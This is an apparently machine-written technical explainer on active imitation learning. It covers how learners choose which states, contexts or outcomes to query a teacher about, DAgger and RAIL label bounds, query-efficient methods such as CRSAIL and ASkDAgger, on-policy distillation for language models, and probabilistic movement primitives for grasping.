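# How an active imitation learner chooses what to ask its teacher

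## What the learner fixes in a query and what the teacher supplies

Imitation learning is a family of methods by which a machine learns a behaviour from a teacher's examples. It is appealing because people can often show a task they would not know how to program, as Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018) explain in their survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) treats "learning from demonstration" and "apprenticeship learning" as other names for the same field. Usually the teacher decides what to show, and the learner has only the recording to learn from. In active imitation learning, the learner makes part of that decision. It sends the teacher a query (a request whose content the learner has chosen) and learns from the answer.

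The content of a query determines how much work the teacher does and what the robot can learn from the reply. One robot asks which way to steer at a given moment, while another asks to see a whole movement with a cup in an awkward place.

### A robot arm that throws a ball

*Active Choice of Teachers, Learning Strategies and Goals* (Nguyen and Oudeyer, 2012) describes a simulated arm that throws a ball, an example simple enough to illustrate the terms. Fourteen numbers determine how the arm accelerates during one movement. The arm releases the ball at the end, and the ball flies some distance and reaches some height.

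The *state* is the condition of the arm and ball at one moment, for instance the arm's angle and speed. An *action* is what the arm does at that moment, such as accelerating. A *policy* is either a rule that gives an action for every state or the fourteen numbers that define a complete throw. A *demonstration* is a sequence of states and actions that the teacher performs. The *outcome* is the effect, here the ball's flight.

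Nguyen and Oudeyer's formulas do not account for a starting situation that changes, so suppose the arm stands on a platform whose height varies from throw to throw. That height is the *context*. It stays constant during a throw but affects the result; with the same fourteen numbers, the ball goes farther from a higher platform. A *task* is a desired outcome in a given context, such as hitting a mark two metres away when the platform is one metre high.

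Two models connect these quantities. Write $s$ for the context, $a$ for the movement and $\omega$ for the outcome. In the notation of Nguyen (2024), in *The intrinsic motivation of reinforcement and imitation learning for sequential tasks*, slightly simplified, they are

$$M: (s, a) \mapsto \omega \qquad\text{and}\qquad L: (s, \omega) \mapsto a.$$

The forward model $M$ predicts where the ball will go if the arm makes a certain movement. The inverse model $L$ gives a movement that should send the ball to a certain place, which is what the robot needs in order to act. The inverse is also the more awkward of the two. A high lob and a flat throw can land on the same mark, so there is no single correct answer, and the average of two good throws may be a bad one. Nguyen and Oudeyer therefore require only that the learner find at least one adequate movement for every outcome. They measure the inverse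 model by its average miss:

$$I = \int P(\omega)\, J\big(\omega,\; M(L(\omega))\big)\, d\omega.$$

For each desired outcome, the inverse model proposes a movement, the learner executes it, and $J$ is the distance between the desired outcome and the actual one. The average weights each outcome by $P(\omega)$, which expresses how much that outcome matters. If the context $s$ varies, both models also take it as an argument, and the average runs over contexts too.

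A throw that misses its target is still useful data, because it shows what that movement does from that platform. Every throw produces a triple of context, movement and outcome.

### Policy, context and outcome

One can read a query as such a triple with blanks in it. The learner fills in some entries and the teacher supplies others.

Nguyen's own division is based on which space the teacher's information operates on. Her 2012 paper with Oudeyer lists the policy space, the outcome space, and combinations of the two. Her 2024 habilitation (a French qualification above the doctorate) repeats the sentence almost word for word and adds the context space. The addition matches a change in the forward model, which took only a movement as input in 2012 but also takes a context in the 2024 version. The 2012 paper uses tennis as an example. A coach who guides your arm through a backhand gives information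 about policy, while one who tells you to hit the right corner with whatever shot you like gives information about outcomes. To extend the example, a coach who feeds you low balls on the backhand side is working in the context space.

A single label per query is incomplete, because the learner's request and the teacher's reply can belong to different spaces. If the learner requests a throw that lands at two metres, it has chosen an outcome, and the teacher replies with a movement. It is clearer to list the request and the reply separately.

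| Query | What the learner fixes | What the teacher returns |
|---|---|---|
| Action query | A state | The action to take in that state |
| Continuation query | A state that the learner has reached | A demonstration of the rest of the movement |
| Context query | A context, such as the position of an object | A whole demonstration that begins there |
| Outcome query | A desired result | A movement that produces it |
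| Start-and-goal query | A context and a desired result | A movement or path from one to the other |
| Decomposition query | A desired result | Subtasks that lead to it |
| Plan check | A state and the learner's proposed action | Approval, a correction or a demonstration |

The action query has the most exact definition. In *Active Imitation Learning* (Judah, Fern and colleagues, 2014), the learner presents a state $s$ to the expert and receives $\pi^*(s)$, the action that the expert's policy $\pi^*$ prescribes there. For the throwing arm, the learner presents an angle and a speed, and the teacher replies with an acceleration. An outcome query requires far more of the teacher, who must produce a whole throw. The robot also receives more than it requested, because the throw shows it both a movement and the place where the ball actually landed. It may then copy the movement (mimicry) or pursue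 the result in its own way (emulation).

Many real queries fall between the pure types. Judah and colleagues describe navigation work by Silver and colleagues in which the learner picks a start and a goal together, so that the expert's likely route crosses unfamiliar terrain. In *ASkDAgger* (Luijkx, 2025), the robot shows the teacher its planned action and reports that it is uncertain. The teacher can approve the plan, relabel it or demonstrate something better. The system turns approved and relabelled plans into training examples, so the teacher gives fewer demonstrations. The training procedure for *PredActor* (2026), a controller for humanoid robots, starts the teacher from states the learner reached in its own runs and records the teacher's whole continuation. The same paper warns against conflating three design choices: who visits the state, who supplies the label, and whether the sample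 joins the stored training data.

The terminology is also inconsistent. Osa and colleagues use "context" for any condition relevant to the task, including the initial state of the robot and the positions of objects. In a dataset with several tasks, it can also include which task the teacher is performing. The mark on the floor is therefore part of the context of a throw in their usage, but an outcome in Nguyen's. Nguyen also uses "task" in two senses. She formally defines a task as a pair of models, forward and inverse, so throwing as a whole is one task, but later in the same chapter she writes of choosing a "task $\omega$", which is a single goal. A reader who compares two algorithms by the words in their abstracts can easily misjudge whether they use the same query.

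### Who decides which data arrive

Nguyen and Oudeyer distinguish four timings for demonstrations: all at the beginning, at a fixed frequency, at the teacher's initiative, or at the learner's. Data fixed before learning starts are passive. A teacher who steps in on seeing an error can respond to the learner's needs but has to watch the whole time. Early work on action advising, in which a teacher suggests moves to a program that learns by trial and error, used this arrangement. According to *Student-Initiated Action Advising via Advice Novelty* (2020), the teacher monitored the student constantly and decided how to distribute advice.

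Nguyen and Oudeyer use "interactive" learning to cover both the teacher's initiative and the learner's, so an interactive learner need not be active. With one of their earlier algorithms, a robot learned to place the float of a fishing rod on water. The robot chose its own goals to explore, but they call it a passive learner because it imitated only when the teacher decided to give a demonstration.

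Learners that initiate their own queries differ in how much control they have over them. In Confidence-Based Autonomy, a method by Chernova and Veloso that Judah and colleagues review, states arrive one at a time as the robot acts, and the robot decides only whether to stop and ask about the current one. Judah and colleagues give their own learner a simulator, in which it can run candidate policies and choose which of the resulting states to send to the expert. A physical robot has less freedom. Taylor, Berrueta and Murphey (2021) point out in *Active Learning in Robotics* that theories of query learning were developed for disembodied algorithms that question an oracle, whereas a robot's actions change the surroundings it is trying to learn about. To ask about a state, the robot must either reach it or have some way of presenting it to the teacher.

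### Why a cloned policy drifts

The simplest use of passive data is behaviour cloning. The designer treats each state in the demonstrations as an input and the teacher's action as the correct output, then fits a policy to the pairs. Suppose that when the policy runs, the arm accelerates a little late. Its next state lies slightly off any path the teacher took, so the policy has less data there and its next action is likely to be worse. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) uses the standard term for this mismatch between training and execution states, covariate shift. More demonstrations reduce the mismatch, but Osa and colleagues note that covering every situation is usually impractical.

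*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives a worst-case bound on the number of mistakes a cloned policy makes. Suppose the policy errs with probability $\epsilon$ on the states the teacher visits, and the movement lasts $T$ steps. If mistakes did not affect later steps, the expected number would be $T\epsilon$. In the worst case, the first mistake takes the learner into unfamiliar states, and it errs on every remaining step. The chance of a first mistake is at most $T\epsilon$ and it leads to at most $T$ mistakes in total, so the expected number is at most $T^2\epsilon$. With 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, that is ten expected mistakes instead of a tenth of one. This quadratic growth does occur in some problems, so it is not just an artefact of a loose proof.

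Their remedy, DAgger (dataset aggregation), lets the learner's policy act, has the teacher label the states it reaches, adds these labels to all earlier data and retrains. If $\epsilon$ now stands for the error on the states the learner itself visits, the extra cost is at most $uT\epsilon$, where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the remaining cost if the teacher takes over afterwards. When the teacher can recover within a few steps, $u$ is a small constant and the extra cost grows at most linearly with $T$. This advantage disappears if a single mistake can't be corrected, because $u$ can then be as large as $T$. In throwing, for example, the arm can make up for a slow start before it releases the ball, but no action can correct the throw after release.

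Quadratic growth was long an argument for asking the teacher during learning. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) weakened that argument considerably by analysing cloning with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy for giving low probability to the teacher's action. If the teacher is deterministic, the same policy applies at every step and the learner's set of candidate policies contains the teacher's, the number of demonstrations needed grows only linearly with $T$. Without further assumptions about the candidates, querying the teacher along the learner's own runs cannot do better. In the paper's experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game, the learner's shortfall from the teacher's performance, measured with rewards on a common scale, did not increase with episode length.

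Foster and colleagues still expect querying to help in practice, and they suggest exploration and easier-to-represent policies as possible reasons. Drift is real, but the worst-case formula is poor evidence that a query beats one more ordinary demonstration. Their result also doesn't cover a robot that requests a demonstration from a new context or for a new outcome, because the learner in their framework receives its starting states at random and asks for actions.

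That robot may have no step-by-step drift, because once the fourteen numbers are set, the throw runs to its end without another decision. Its gaps are in the distances the demonstrations don't cover. If all the demonstrated throws landed between one and two metres, for example, the inverse model's output for a four-metre throw is a guess.

### Uncertainty that a query can remove

To find such gaps, the learner needs a selection rule, a score that ranks possible queries. The obvious score is uncertainty, which comes in two kinds. Suppose the teacher's throws at the two-metre mark scatter by twenty centimetres because the teacher's hand is unsteady. Fifty more demonstrations will pin down the average but won't reduce the scatter. At four metres the robot has seen no throws, so three would teach it a great deal. Only this lack of knowledge is *epistemic* uncertainty, which more data could remove.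 If the rule scored queries by any kind of variability, the robot would keep asking for throws at the two-metre mark.

A robot cannot measure its epistemic uncertainty directly, so designers use proxies. According to *Physical AI* (2026), ThriftyDAgger requests help when several policies disagree, which it takes as a sign that the state is novel, or when its estimated chance of completing the task is low. The method in *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction* (Firouzkouhi, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann, 2025) measures the distance from a visited state to the $K$-th nearest state that the expert has already labelled, and queries the expert only when that distance exceeds a threshold. Nguyen's own algorithms mostly use competence progress instead, which is the recent improvement in the learner's ability to reach outcomes in some region.

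### Three definitions of active imitation learning

Clouse (1996) had a learner "ask for help" in *On integrating apprentice learning and reinforcement learning*, before the idea had its current name. Nguyen quotes him as saying that the learner is completely responsible for the interaction, and that the trainer always gives an action when the learner asks for one. Judah and colleagues place his work among studies in which the learner also explores on its own and receives rewards.

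In *Active Imitation Learning*, Shon, Verma and Rao (2007) chose the name by analogy with other kinds of active learning. Their definition, as Nguyen quotes it, covers cases where an observer can "influence the frequency and the value of demonstrations". This is loose enough to allow requests for more than single actions, and to include a learner that controls only how often it sees a demonstration. Shon and colleagues also dropped the assumption that the teacher is always willing to help. Their mentor pursues its own rewards, so the learner has to consider when the mentor will agree to help, and can make a side payment for that help.

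Judah and colleagues use the same name for a much narrower problem. The learner asks about specific states, the expert labels them with correct actions, and the learner tries to find a policy nearly as good as the expert's with as few queries as possible. The expert is always helpful. There is no reward signal, so the learner finds out about the expert's policy only from the answers. They criticise DAgger for needing too many labels by this standard, since its first round alone needs about as many as passive learning and further rounds add more.

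Nguyen uses the term broadly, for methods that actively combine a robot's own exploration with a teacher's guidance, including the kind of exploration that Judah and colleagues exclude. Both senses are still in use. Firouzkouhi and colleagues use the term to mean requesting expert actions at visited states. Hou (2025), in *Active Robot Curriculum Learning from Online Human Demonstrations*, lists it as a keyword, but the robot in that paper asks people for whole demonstrations in situations of gradually increasing difficulty. A query is a request for a single action in the first paper and for a complete demonstration in the second, so their query counts are not comparable.

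## Asking for the correct action in a chosen state

The smallest query a learner can send is a single state, which the teacher answers with a single action, or *label*. Judah and colleagues studied this query because whole demonstrations can be tedious or impractical to give. One of their test cases is a battle in the strategy game Wargus. Few players can control a squad well in real time, and doing it in slow motion takes a long time. It is much less work to look at a frozen position and say which enemy one soldier should attack. The question is how many labels a learner needs if it chooses the states itself.

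### Finding one switching point

Suppose the state is a single number between 0 and 1, such as the scaled tilt of a pole. Below some unknown point the correct action is "push left", and above it "push right". The learner only has to find that point. It asks about 0.5 first. If the answer is "push left", the point is higher, so the learner asks about 0.75 next. Each answer halves the remaining interval, so seven answers shrink it to 1/128 of the range.

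If the states arrive at random instead, the nearest labelled state on each side of the switch is on average about $1/n$ away after $n$ labels. Getting within 1% on each side takes about 100 labels, and shrinking the whole gap to 1% takes about 200. For a precision of one in a thousand, bisection needs ten labels and random sampling needs one or two thousand. The number of labels needed grows with $\log(1/\epsilon)$ when the learner chooses the states and with $1/\epsilon$ when they arrive at random, where $\epsilon$ is the error the designer will accept. Most random labels are wasted because earlier labels already determine the answer. Once the teacher has said "right" at 0.75, for example, the answer at 0.9 is certain.

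A learner can save nearly as many labels without full control over the states. Judah and colleagues describe an algorithm by Cohn, Atlas and Ladner (1994) that draws states at random and asks for a label only if two rules that fit all earlier answers disagree about the state. Here, it asks only when a state falls inside the remaining gap. If the switch is in the middle of the range, 100 random draws need about nine labels on average. The other 91 states need no labels, so they add no effort if drawing states takes none.

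Both methods depend on a teacher who makes no mistakes. Bisection never returns to a half it has discarded, so if the first answer is wrong, the search ends up near 0.5 however many correct answers follow. With one wrong answer in ten, all seven answers are correct only 48% of the time. Asking each question three times and taking the majority raises that to 82%, but takes 21 labels. This fix assumes errors are equally likely everywhere. But a person probably hesitates most near the switch, where the two actions are almost equally good, and bisection asks nearly all its questions there.

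The boundary also has to be simple. Suppose "right" is also correct in a narrow strip, 1% of the range wide, deep inside the "left" region. "Left" answers on both sides of the strip do not reveal it. Until a query lands in the strip, choosing states is little better than drawing them at random, and either method takes something like 100 labels to find it. Judah and colleagues report proven lower bounds under which no active learner can improve on passive learning across all problems, even if the candidate rules have finite VC dimension (a limit on how many points the rules can label in every possible way).

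### Why ordinary active learning asks about the wrong states

Ordinary active learning, of the kind used to classify documents, assumes that unlabelled examples are easy to get from the same source as those the finished classifier will be used on. In imitation learning, these examples would be the states the teacher's policy visits, but the learner doesn't have that policy and has to query the teacher to find them. To see where the teacher would be after 50 steps, it has to ask for an action 50 times and carry out each answer. An active learner typically inspects about as many unlabelled examples as a passive learner labels, so if it needs queries to get each example, active learning no longer saves any.

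Judah and colleagues use a simulated bicycle to show why the shortcut of treating all states as equally likely fails. A learner that searches all possible states for uncertainty finds plenty of it in states where no action can prevent a crash. The teacher's answer is useless there, and a human teacher would soon tire of such questions. In their experiments, almost every query from the two learners that sampled states uniformly was about such a state.

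### The reduction, step by step

*Active Imitation Learning via Reduction to I.I.D. Active Learning* (Judah, Fern and Dietterich, 2012) avoids the problem by using a simulator. It reduces imitation to a series of ordinary active-learning problems, each with a pool of states that the learner can generate without asking the teacher. A longer 2014 article, with Tadepalli as fourth author, refined the analysis. It assumes that a run lasts $T$ steps and earns a reward between 0 and 1 at each, that the teacher always gives the same action in the same state, and that the learner's candidate policies include the teacher's.

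The easier case is a policy that may use a different rule at every step:

1. The simulator generates starting states. An ordinary active learner asks the teacher about some of them and fits a rule for step 1.
2. The simulator applies that rule to fresh starting states. The states it reaches form the pool for step 2, and the active learner asks about some of those and fits a second rule.
3. The process repeats, running all the rules learned so far, until there are $T$ of them.

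This is an active version of forward training, an earlier algorithm by Ross and Bagnell. Each rule learns from the states it will face. If every rule errs with probability at most $\epsilon$ on its own pool, the finished policy earns at most $\epsilon T^2$ less than the teacher. So an error of at most $\rho/T^2$ per rule keeps the shortfall within $\rho$.

Training a separate policy for every step is impractical when $T$ is large, and the resulting policy cannot run for longer than $T$ steps. RAIL (Reduction-based Active Imitation Learning) learns one policy for all steps. It starts with an arbitrary policy, runs it in the simulator and pools the states from every step. The active learner asks the teacher about states in that pool and fits a new policy to the answers. RAIL then runs the new policy in the simulator and repeats the cycle $T$ times.

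The early pools may look nothing like the teacher's states, so the proof relies on all policies sharing the same starting states. After the first round, the policy mostly agrees with the teacher on step 1, so it mostly reaches the teacher's states at step 2. The second round then extends the agreement to step 2, and so on. An average error of $\epsilon$ over $T$ steps could fall entirely on one step, so each round can lower the probability of agreement by up to $T\epsilon$. After $T$ rounds, the policy agrees with the teacher throughout a run with probability at least $1 - T^2\epsilon$. A run on which they disagree loses at most $T$ in reward, so the policy's expected reward falls short of the teacher's by at most $\epsilon T^3$.

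To turn these bounds into label counts, let $N_p(\epsilon, \delta)$ be the number of labels that is enough for a passive learner to reach error $\epsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. Let $N_a(\epsilon, \delta, D)$ be the corresponding number for an active learner whose unlabelled states come from pool $D$. The table gives the number of labels that is enough to keep the total shortfall to at most $\rho$.

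| Kind of policy | Passive | Active |
|---|---|---|
| Changes with time | $T \cdot N_p(\rho/T^2,\ \delta/T)$ | $\sum_{t=1}^{T} N_a(\rho/T^2,\ \delta/T,\ D_t)$ |
| Same rule at every step | $T \cdot N_p(\rho/T^2,\ \delta)$ | $\sum_{t=1}^{T} N_a(\rho/T^3,\ \delta/T,\ D_t)$ |

For policies that change with time, asking needs no more labels than passive learning, as long as the underlying active learner is never worse than a passive one. RAIL has no such guarantee, because it requires an error $T$ times smaller. If every pool behaves like the single switching point, RAIL needs on the order of $T\log(T^3/\rho)$ labels, compared with $T^3/\rho$ for passive learning. With 100 steps and a permitted shortfall of 1, and ignoring constants, that is about 2,000 labels against a million. If choosing states saves no labels on any pool, RAIL's bound is $T$ times the passive one, or a hundred million labels.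 Judah and colleagues leave open whether an algorithm could achieve the large saving and also guarantee never needing more labels than passive learning.

In the 2012 paper the active count is the same for every pool $D_t$, but in the 2014 version it depends on the states the learner happens to generate, and nobody can check in advance that these are favourable. The passive count may also be too high. If Foster, Block and Misra are right that the number of demonstrations grows only linearly with $T$, and each demonstration contains $T$ labels, the passive figure in the example falls from a million to about 10,000. The active learner would still need fewer labels, by a factor of about five.

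### From the proof to working software

RAIL as analysed throws away its labels after each round and spends many queries on the poor policies of the early rounds. The practical version, RAIL-DA, keeps every label and asks one question per round. It trains five policies on random resamples of the labels so far and runs each in the simulator to build a pool of states. Its selection rule is

$$s^* = \arg\max_s\ \mathrm{VE}(s)\,\hat d(s).$$

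Here $\mathrm{VE}(s)$ is the entropy of the five policies' votes on what to do in state $s$. It is zero if they agree and largest if they split evenly. The factor $\hat d(s)$ estimates how common states like $s$ are in the pool. If only one of the five policies lets the bicycle fall in a particular way, the states in that fall get a low weight even if the votes on them are split.

On cart-pole, where a cart moves left or right to keep a pole upright, RAIL-DA matched the teacher after 30 to 35 queries. The passive learner, which asked about each state along the teacher's path in order, took about 100 to come close. RAIL-DA's chosen states clustered around the line where the teacher's action changes from left to right, much as in bisection. On the bicycle, RAIL-DA matched the teacher after just over 50 queries. A variant that asked 100 questions per round got worse during its first round, because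 all of those questions were about the states of a policy that crashed early.

Results in the other domains were more mixed. In Wargus, passive learning improved quickly for 20 queries and then stalled, while RAIL-DA kept improving on 16 maps it had not trained on. In a motorway simulator, uniform sampling with a committee vote did about as well as RAIL-DA, since the learner can learn something about driving from almost any traffic situation. In the fifth domain, pronunciation, the learner assigns a stress mark or a sound to each letter of a word. RAIL-DA did best overall, although its density factor made little difference for the sounds.

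These comparisons count every label equally, which favours the active learner. A cart-pole run lasts 5,000 steps, so the passive learner's 100 labels cover only the first 2% of one run, where neighbouring states are nearly identical. A person balancing the pole could supply thousands of labels in a single run. The teachers were also programs, which answer instantly and consistently. Judah and colleagues call it overly simplistic to count every query the same, and note that a person may find a set of related questions easier to answer than unrelated ones.

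### Deciding when to interrupt the teacher

RAIL-DA searches a simulator for its next question. A robot without a simulator has to decide whether to ask about each state as it encounters it. Confidence-based autonomy, an earlier method by Chernova and Veloso, asks whenever the policy's confidence drops below a threshold. According to Luijkx, their 2007 version combined the policy's confidence with the distance to the nearest demonstrated state. Judah and colleagues found the threshold hard to set. On cart-pole, the method learned quickly but stopped asking too early and stayed below the teacher's level. Starting with more training data helped, but required more of the labels the method was meant to save.

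DAgger cannot stop asking too early, because it asks about every state the learner visits. But it can make many more queries than it needs. In an experiment by Firouzkouhi and colleagues with a simulated double pendulum, DAgger started with 1,000 labelled states and reached the teacher's level after about 1,900 queries, but made about 15,500 over the whole of training.

CRSAIL (December 2025) asks only about states that are far from those already labelled. To set the threshold, it first runs a cloned policy without asking anything and records how far each state lies from its fifth-nearest labelled neighbour. The threshold is the distance that a chosen share $\alpha$ of these states exceeds. With $\alpha = 0.93$, almost all the states the initial policy visits count as new. The threshold stays fixed while labels accumulate and the policy improves, so the rate of asking falls. Recalibrating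 during training largely removed this decline. The method borrows from conformal prediction, whose statistical guarantee on such thresholds assumes that future states resemble the calibration states. That assumption fails once the policy changes, so $\alpha$ can be used to raise or lower the query rate but doesn't guarantee a particular one.

| Task | CRSAIL's queries as a share of DAgger's | Compared with the most economical earlier method |
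|---|---|---|
| Balancing a double pendulum | 3.4% | 65% fewer |
| Pushing a cylinder with a seven-joint arm | 28.3% | 48% fewer |
| Hopping on one leg | 36.7% | 33% more |

The hopping teacher usually falls after a few hops, so its data mix good and bad states, and distance from them is less informative. Even on the pendulum, CRSAIL saves queries mainly by making few of them once the policy works. With 1,000 initial labels, it needed 164 queries on average to reach the teacher's level, while ThriftyDAgger, the best earlier method there, needed 175. Over all of training, they made 254 and 1,843 queries. These counts exclude the initial 1,000 to 20,000 labels, and Firouzkouhi and colleagues did not test whether a few more ordinary demonstrations would have worked as well.

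A distance rule does not use the teacher's answers. In the one-dimensional example, it would spread its questions evenly across the range and need about 100 to place the switch within 1%. It removes duplicates, which is valuable for a robot that passes through nearly the same state thousands of times, but it does not reduce the number of questions logarithmically, as bisection does.

ASkDAgger (August 2025) reduces the work of answering by letting the teacher review the robot's plan. Luijkx tried this with a robot arm that inserts bolts of four colours into seven holes of a model engine. If the command is for a red bolt and the robot plans to take a green one, the teacher can mark the plan as the correct response to a different command and then click on the right bolt and hole, so one mistake yields two training examples. Late in a session of 150 demonstrations, most new examples came from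 plans the teacher had simply approved.

ASkDAgger also has a different rule for when to ask. The designer sets the share of the robot's failures that should trigger a query beforehand, such as 90%, and the software adjusts its uncertainty threshold to maintain that share. It can only tell whether a plan was good by asking, so it also queries at random, with a probability of 20% in the robot tasks. In simulated tabletop tasks, ASkDAgger matched or outperformed SafeDAgger and ThriftyDAgger with fewer demonstrations from the teacher, and its advantage was clearest on objects outside the set of training commands. But each query still interrupts the teacher, even if they approve the plan and don't need to demonstrate. As with CRSAIL, the experiments compared it only with other active learners, so they don't measure the gain over passively received demonstrations.

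### A language model as the teacher

Developers of language models use the same query on a much larger scale. The state is the text so far, and the action is the next token, a word or part of one. In on-policy distillation, a small student model writes an answer and a stronger teacher model scores every token of it. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, which the AI company published in October 2025, names DAgger as an inspiration. The penalty for a token $x_{t+1}$ is

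$$\log \pi_{\text{student}}(x_{t+1} \mid x_{1..t}) - \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(x_{t+1} \mid x_{1..t}),$$

so it is high where the student favours a token that the teacher considers unlikely. In one example, the student treats a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic. The heaviest penalties fall on the tokens that begin the wrong line of reasoning. The wrong final answer gets almost none, because it follows predictably from what came before.

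The passive alternative is to train the student on text that the teacher wrote. Thinking Machines used 400,000 teacher-written solutions to bring a model with eight billion parameters to 60% on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems. It estimated by extrapolation that reaching 70% would take about two million solutions. Training with feedback on the student's own answers reached 70% with about 77,000 prompts and between 9 and 30 times less computation, depending on whether one counts the computation used to write the teacher's solutions. The method has since spread to very large models. According to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), NVIDIA trained its flagship Nemotron 3 Ultra with feedback from more than ten specialised teachers.

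In this procedure, the teacher scores every state the student reaches, so the student does not choose among them. *TIP* (Xu, Sang and colleagues, 2026) examines which of these scores the student needs. Training on only half the tokens, favouring those where the student was uncertain, matched or beat the accuracy of training on all of them in most tests. For one pair of models, accuracy rose from 76.7% to 78.6% on a standard mathematics benchmark. But a rule based on the student's uncertainty cannot separate confident correct tokens from confident wrong ones. Training only on tokens where the student was confident and the teacher strongly disagreed, fewer than 10% of the total, gave 76.1%. On a travel-planning task, training on the 20% of tokens that best fitted this description did better than training on all of them (12.6% against 11.7%), perhaps because one confident mistake, such as booking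 a closed venue, can ruin a whole plan.

In practice, the hidden strip in the one-dimensional example corresponds to confident errors. ASkDAgger's random queries offer some protection against them, and it gives extra weight to low-uncertainty failures when it retrains the robot. Xu and colleagues can find such errors directly only because the teacher has already scored every token. Their method reduces training memory by up to 47% when it keeps half the tokens, but the teacher does as much work as before, so it would not spare a human teacher any effort. Disagreement alone is also an imperfect guide. *DIAL-OPD* (2026) reports that picking tokens by the size of the teacher's correction works better than picking them at random but can concentrate training on tokens that hinder learning.

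### States the teacher would never meet

A learner's own runs reach states the teacher would avoid, and some of those are worth asking about. If the bicycle leans too far but can still recover, the teacher's answer provides information that demonstrations of smooth riding leave out. Once the fall is unavoidable, any action is as good as another. A rule based on distance from the labelled states cannot tell these cases apart, because both are far away. This is less of a problem for the double pendulum, since its runs end at failure.

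Language models that work as agents run into the same difficulty. A weak student that tries to repair a software bug over many turns often goes wrong early, and the teacher then spends its effort on attempts that are already lost. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, responded by letting the teacher take some of the turns. In round $i$, the policy that acts is the mixture

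$$\mu_i = \beta_i\,\pi_{\text{teacher}} + (1-\beta_i)\,\pi_{\text{student}},$$

where $\beta_i$ is the probability that the teacher takes a given turn, and it shrinks towards zero over training. The teacher supplies the correct action at every turn, whoever acts. Students with four and eight billion parameters went on to solve 27.3% and 29.8% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real software issues. That was 3.9 and 3.6 points more than with on-policy distillation, and both students also beat counterparts trained passively on the teacher's own successful runs.

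A human teacher could also decline to answer. Judah and colleagues suggest a "bad query" reply for states where the teacher has no preference. In earlier work, they used such replies to choose later questions but not to train the policy, even though the learner can infer from a refusal that it should avoid that state.

### Actions that people cannot name

RAIL's analysis assumes a finite set of actions, which fits its test domains. The cart has two actions, and the bicycle has five fixed combinations of steering force and body movement. By contrast, the arm that pushes a cylinder needs seven numbers at every instant. Firouzkouhi and colleagues could query a teacher about it because the teacher was a trained program, but a tennis coach who knows what a good serve looks like can't state the acceleration of the elbow halfway through. Continuous actions also weaken the mathematical case for asking,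 because there is no single point where the correct action switches. The right number may change a little from each state to the next, so a label gives less information about distant states.

ASkDAgger avoids the problem by asking about larger units of action. The robot already knows how to grasp and place, so the teacher only has to click on an object and a destination. Luijkx recommends the method for this level of control but not for tasks that need rapid feedback. If the robot lacks such skills, the teacher can take over and demonstrate the rest of the movement from the uncertain state. Even when actions have names, experiments are needed to find out whether people can reliably name the correct one for a state shown out of context.

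## Asking for a demonstration with an object in a chosen place

A teacher who cannot name the right action can often demonstrate the movement by guiding the robot's arm by hand while the motors support the arm's weight. The learner then cannot choose individual actions, but it can choose the situation in which the teacher demonstrates. Conkey and Hermans (2019), in *Active Learning of Probabilistic Movement Primitives*, applied this idea to a robot that must pick up a drill from anywhere on a table. The robot chooses the drill's position and orientation, and the teacher demonstrates a whole grasping movement for that placement.

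### How the robot stores a movement

A *movement primitive* is a compact description of a complete movement that a robot can adapt to new goals. The probabilistic kind describes a family of similar movements. It builds the hand's pose $y_t$ at each moment $t$ from a set of fixed curves, collected in a matrix $\Psi_t$:

$$y_t = \Psi_t w + \text{noise}, \qquad w \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu_w, \Sigma_w).$$

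The weights $w$ set how much each curve contributes, so every demonstration becomes one list of numbers. The mean $\mu_w$ is the typical movement, and the covariance $\Sigma_w$ records how the demonstrations varied. To send the hand to a desired pose $y^*$ at time $t$, the robot shifts the mean:

$$\mu_w^* = \mu_w + K\,(y^* - \Psi_t\mu_w), \qquad K = \Sigma_w\Psi_t^{\top}\big(\Sigma^* + \Psi_t\Sigma_w\Psi_t^{\top}\big)^{-1}.$$

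The bracket after $K$ is the gap between the desired pose and the typical one, and $\Sigma^*$ sets how exactly the hand must reach its target. The factor $K$ spreads the correction over the whole movement. If hands that ended farther left in the demonstrations also swung left early on, a target farther left also changes the early part of the movement. It matters where the teacher puts the drill, because the robot has no evidence about how to adapt if all the demonstrations ended in the same place.

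One primitive cannot cover the whole table. Near the robot's base the teacher mostly grasped the drill from above, and farther away from the side, and an average of the two would be a poor grasp. The robot therefore keeps a library of primitives. It converts each new demonstration into weights and measures their *Mahalanobis distance* from every primitive $j$:

$$d(w, \theta_j) = \sqrt{(w-\mu_j)^{\top}\,\Sigma_j^{-1}\,(w-\mu_j)}.$$

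This measures distance in units of the spread of the primitive's demonstrations. A ten-centimetre deviation therefore counts as larger for a primitive whose demonstrations agree to within two centimetres than for one whose demonstrations vary by twenty.

To decide what counts as close, the robot draws random movements from the primitive, measures their distances, discards outliers and uses the largest remaining distance as the limit. If a demonstration falls within that limit, the robot adds it to the primitive and updates the primitive's mean and covariance. The new covariance blends the old one with the spread of the demonstrations, so that a single example cannot distort it. If a demonstration is beyond the limit of every primitive, the robot creates a new primitive, with the demonstration's weights as the mean and a standard covariance as a placeholder.

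### Four ways to rank placements

The robot must also estimate how well its library covers an unseen placement. It records its hand poses relative to the drill in successful grasps. For a new placement $\eta$, it computes the corresponding hand poses and checks how well each primitive can reach them. Bayes' rule then gives $p(z \mid \eta)$, the probability that primitive $z$ is the right one for the placement. The robot requests the placement with the highest score. Below, $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the most likely and second most likely primitives.

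| Selection rule | Score | Placement with the highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Least confident | $1 - p(z_1 \mid \eta)$ | The best primitive has a low probability |
| Minimum margin | $p(z_2 \mid \eta) - p(z_1 \mid \eta)$ | The best two primitives are almost tied |
| Maximum entropy | $-\sum_z p(z \mid \eta)\log p(z \mid \eta)$ | The probability is spread evenly over the primitives |
| Greatest Mahalanobis distance | $\min_j d(\eta, \theta_j)$ | Even the nearest primitive is far away |

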